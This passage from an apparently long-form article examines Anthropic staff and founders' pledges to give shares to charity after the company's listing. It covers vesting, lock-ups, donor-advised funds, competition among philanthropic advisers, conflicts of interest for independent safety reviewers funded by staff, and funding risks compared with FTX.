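| Founders' 80% | 1.36 billion | $113 billion | $152 billion | Promised, not binding |
| Public Benefit Fund | About 850 million | $71 billion | $95 billion | Under Anthropic's control |
| Company match | Over 550 million | $46 billion | $62 billion | Reserved until staff give |
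| Staff pledges | About 240 million | $20 billion | $27 billion | Promised |

The commitments come to about $250 billion at the offer price, though some shares may be counted twice if founders also give through the matching programme.

Donors have transferred far less. Staff gave shares to charity in August, and Anthropic matched them in October with about 28 million shares worth $2 billion, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. The staff gifts must have been worth between $0.7 billion and $2 billion, depending on how many donors qualified for the higher matching rate. Staff and company together had therefore given away $2.7 billion to $4 billion, less than 2% of the $250 billion. Protos does not report how much of this has reached working charities.

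### From stock to grant

An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2022 and wants to give away 20,000 shares must own them first. Technology companies usually grant stock that *vests*, or becomes the employee's property, in stages over several years, and Anthropic matches only gifts of vested shares. If she leaves early, she loses her unvested shares and can't make the gifts she planned from them.

She also has to wait out the *lock-up*, an agreement not to sell shares for a fixed period after a listing. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most need a *10b5-1 plan*, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many employees must then wait 60 days before the first sale. The Associated Press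 reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring.

The main dates come from the German market report *Anthropic Aktie*, and the two largest amounts from an earlier version of the prospectus that Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* summarises:

| Date | Most shares that could become tradable |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
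| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| After annual results, expected around 24 February | 1.7 billion |
| After first-quarter results, or by 17 May at the latest | 3 billion |

These amounts include shares held by outside investors, and nobody has to sell. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* predicted that the first money would reach donor-advised funds in the second quarter of 2027. The August gifts arrived well before that, but the estimate still looks about right for most of the shares.

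Once she is free to give, the engineer transfers her 20,000 shares to a donor-advised fund. Anthropic works with several providers, including Daffy. She can't take the shares back, but she normally avoids capital gains tax on them. Anthropic adds 60,000 shares because she joined early, so her account holds 80,000, worth $6.6 million at the offer price. A colleague hired in 2025 who gave the same number would have 40,000 in their account.

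The provider then sells the shares. Her account would have received $5.9 million at the November low and $9 million at the 1 December price. If the provider sells immediately, she gives up any later rise but can promise a charity a fixed sum.

Finally, she recommends grants, and the provider checks each recipient and pays. This step has no deadline. If she recommends grants worth a fifth of the money she and Anthropic have transferred each year, charities will receive about $1.3 million in the first year. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

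An adviser can do the most good before the engineer chooses any charity. If she sold her 20,000 shares and gave the cash, she would lose a match worth about $5 million. This match also adds more than Open Philanthropy's offer to the Long-Term Future Fund did, because Anthropic's reserved shares go to charity only if staff give.

### Competition for the new donors

Coefficient Giving is best placed to advise these donors. It already runs funds for large outside donors, and told Transformer it had raised more than $300 million from outside donors for global health and wellbeing in the last few years. In July it increased its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work. Alexander Berger said that month Coefficient "might grow a lot", but he did not expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role.

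Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as the other advisers likely to benefit. Longview's second tier suits Anthropic staff especially well, because they already know the arguments about AI and many can easily give $100,000 a year. Founders Pledge has attracted AI company founders, such as David Silver, but its usual approach offers less to employees who already have shares to give.

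Charities are also approaching donors directly. Some Anthropic employees have hosted charity representatives at the company's San Francisco offices, according to Takvim. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, has met a couple of employees but thinks his relationships with their advisers may matter more. He told the Associated Press that anyone who can find a future billionaire's phone number will soon be "knocking down their door", so his group has tried to be slow and respectful. Donors in this position have good reason to want an adviser who can say no for them, but that adviser then has a lot of power over which charities they meet.

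The causes the donors favour are only partly known. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that most of the money will go to AI safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism. Takvim also mentions animal welfare, and Woo expects money for causes that mainstream philanthropy overlooks (*What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*). More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, according to the Swedish outlet Dagens PS (*Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*), which cites the *Financial Times*. That is equivalent to about 1% of the workforce of 5,300, too few to assume that the typical employee shares the movement's priorities.

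None of these accounts names nuclear weapons as a favourite cause. The nuclear funders therefore have to make their case to people who work on AI. Advisers with large AI teams will find it easy to recommend more of the AI grants these donors already like. An adviser who believes the nuclear field is badly underfunded should raise it with these clients even if they don't ask.

AI safety may have trouble spending all the money that donors with AI wealth could give it. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If AI safety received 1% of that, it would have more than four times its rough total for 2024. There may not be enough experienced managers to spend the money well, so some donors would do more good by paying to train managers or by choosing a less crowded cause.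 GiveDirectly, the cash transfer charity, has spent months looking for limits on how much it can spend. One limit was that recipients need mobile phones, so it arranged a supply of handsets at about $15 each.

### Donors who own part of the company under review

Many of the groups that donors with wealth from Anthropic are likely to fund may have to evaluate the company. In February 2026 Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. The update recommends that large AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. METR and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute are possible reviewers.

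Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, raised the problem himself. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer reports that he described many employees as "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and said they "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers. A reviewer could therefore pass the company's test by owning no Anthropic shares, yet still get most of its budget from Anthropic's staff.

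The founders' promise reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. A founder with $20 billion in shares who gives away 80% will keep $4 billion. If a harsh review cut the share price by 10%, he would lose $400 million of his own money, and the charities he planned to support would lose $1.6 billion. Even a founder who didn't care about his own wealth would have a reason to hope for a gentle review. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so they can influence how the company behaves and who has the money to criticise it.

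Pledging shares also gives employees some influence over the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, explains that staff receive special shares with votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Together with the founders, they can overrule the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. This could protect the company's mission from ordinary investors. Advisers should explain this influence to grantees who might otherwise think of the donor as an outsider.

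Critics fear that these donors will avoid groups that threaten the AI industry. One EA Forum commenter, quoted by Transformer, predicted that they would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". According to Transformer, it is reasonable to suspect that little of the money will reach PauseAI, Evitable or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which are all more confrontational than the groups Anthropic might choose as reviewers. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, and critics consider this motivated reasoning from someone whose family fortune depends on one of those companies.

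Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but a spokesperson told *The New York Times* that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The transfer addresses concerns about personal greed, but a non-profit that still holds the shares will have more to give away when their price rises.

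Elmore's accusation goes beyond the evidence. A funder can reject a campaign for a pause because it thinks a pause would fail or do harm. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the accusation, so it does pay for some work that embarrasses it. (Longview has also funded Transformer's publisher, as Transformer discloses.) The critics have a stronger argument that doesn't assume bad faith. People who work at Anthropic have mostly decided that building advanced AI carefully is better than leaving it to others, so they will naturally find groups that share this view more convincing than groups that want their employer to stop building it.

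Anthropic knows that money can change what its staff want. Fortune (2026) relays an Axios report that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted that he would not be happy. An employee choosing between a friendly auditor and a hostile one faces a much milder version of the same question, without anyone asking her about it.

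The simplest safeguard advisers can suggest is to have a donor-advised fund sell its Anthropic shares at once, so that the money available for grants no longer depends on the company. This doesn't help with the shares the donor keeps. Pooled funds offer more protection if their managers own no AI stock and donors can't choose or veto recipients. But a manager who wants the same donors to give again may still avoid a grant that would anger them.

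Reviewers can protect their independence by limiting the share of their income that comes from the combined staff of any company they review. Under a 20% limit, a group with a $4 million budget could accept up to $800,000 from Anthropic's staff. The group should also publish the actual percentage each year. Grants paid three or four years in advance would also help, because a reviewer that already has the money can publish an unfavorable result without losing next year's salaries.

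Longview's private funds make such checks harder, since outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic employees' donations to the Frontier AI Fund support a group that reviews Anthropic. Longview could publish the percentage of the fund that comes from employees of AI companies without naming any donors. It could also let people who own no shares in AI companies choose a tenth of the grants, and reserve that money for groups that want tougher limits on the industry. Some of those grants would be poor, but the fund could answer Elmore much better.

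### How the risk differs from FTX

Anthropic's money comes from a much sounder source than FTX's did. The company earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. In June it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it then raised more than $107 billion from its listing and a private share sale.

Clawbacks are also much less likely. Anthropic's employees give shares they have earned, not money that a company owes its creditors, and Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that nobody would claw these gifts back even if the AI industry collapsed. Anthropic's matching gifts consist of its own shares, so they mainly reduce other shareholders' stakes and take little that a creditor could claim.

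But charities could still receive less from Anthropic's shareholders than they expect. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing, equal to more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If growth slows sharply, the shares could lose most of their value even without fraud. PitchBook, a research firm, expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for the stock, as locked-up shares come onto the market, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Most employees will first be able to give large amounts in those same months, when the stock may be weak.

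The donors would also all lose money at once if their company's share price fell. Suppose a safety group with a $5 million budget receives $3 million of it from 30 Anthropic employees. The group looks well protected by the concentration measure, but if the share price halves and all 30 employees halve their gifts, it loses $1.5 million, or 30% of its income. Coefficient might be less able to help than it was after FTX collapsed, depending on how much Anthropic stock Tuna and Moskovitz's non-profit still holds.

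Some donors have a reason to keep their shares anyway. If Anthropic's value rises because AI is advancing faster than expected, safety work may also become more urgent, so the donor would have more money when it is needed most. This is a reasonable argument for holding part of a large fortune in shares, but relying on those shares is a poor way to fund salaries, because a safety group still needs its researchers in years when the stock falls.

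FTX had promised its money to particular charities, but Anthropic's founders have named few recipients. A charity that hires because it expects some of the $112 billion would be doing so without a promise of funding. An adviser can make grants more reliable by asking clients to sell enough shares to cover a whole grant before they announce it, and to pay the first two years in advance.
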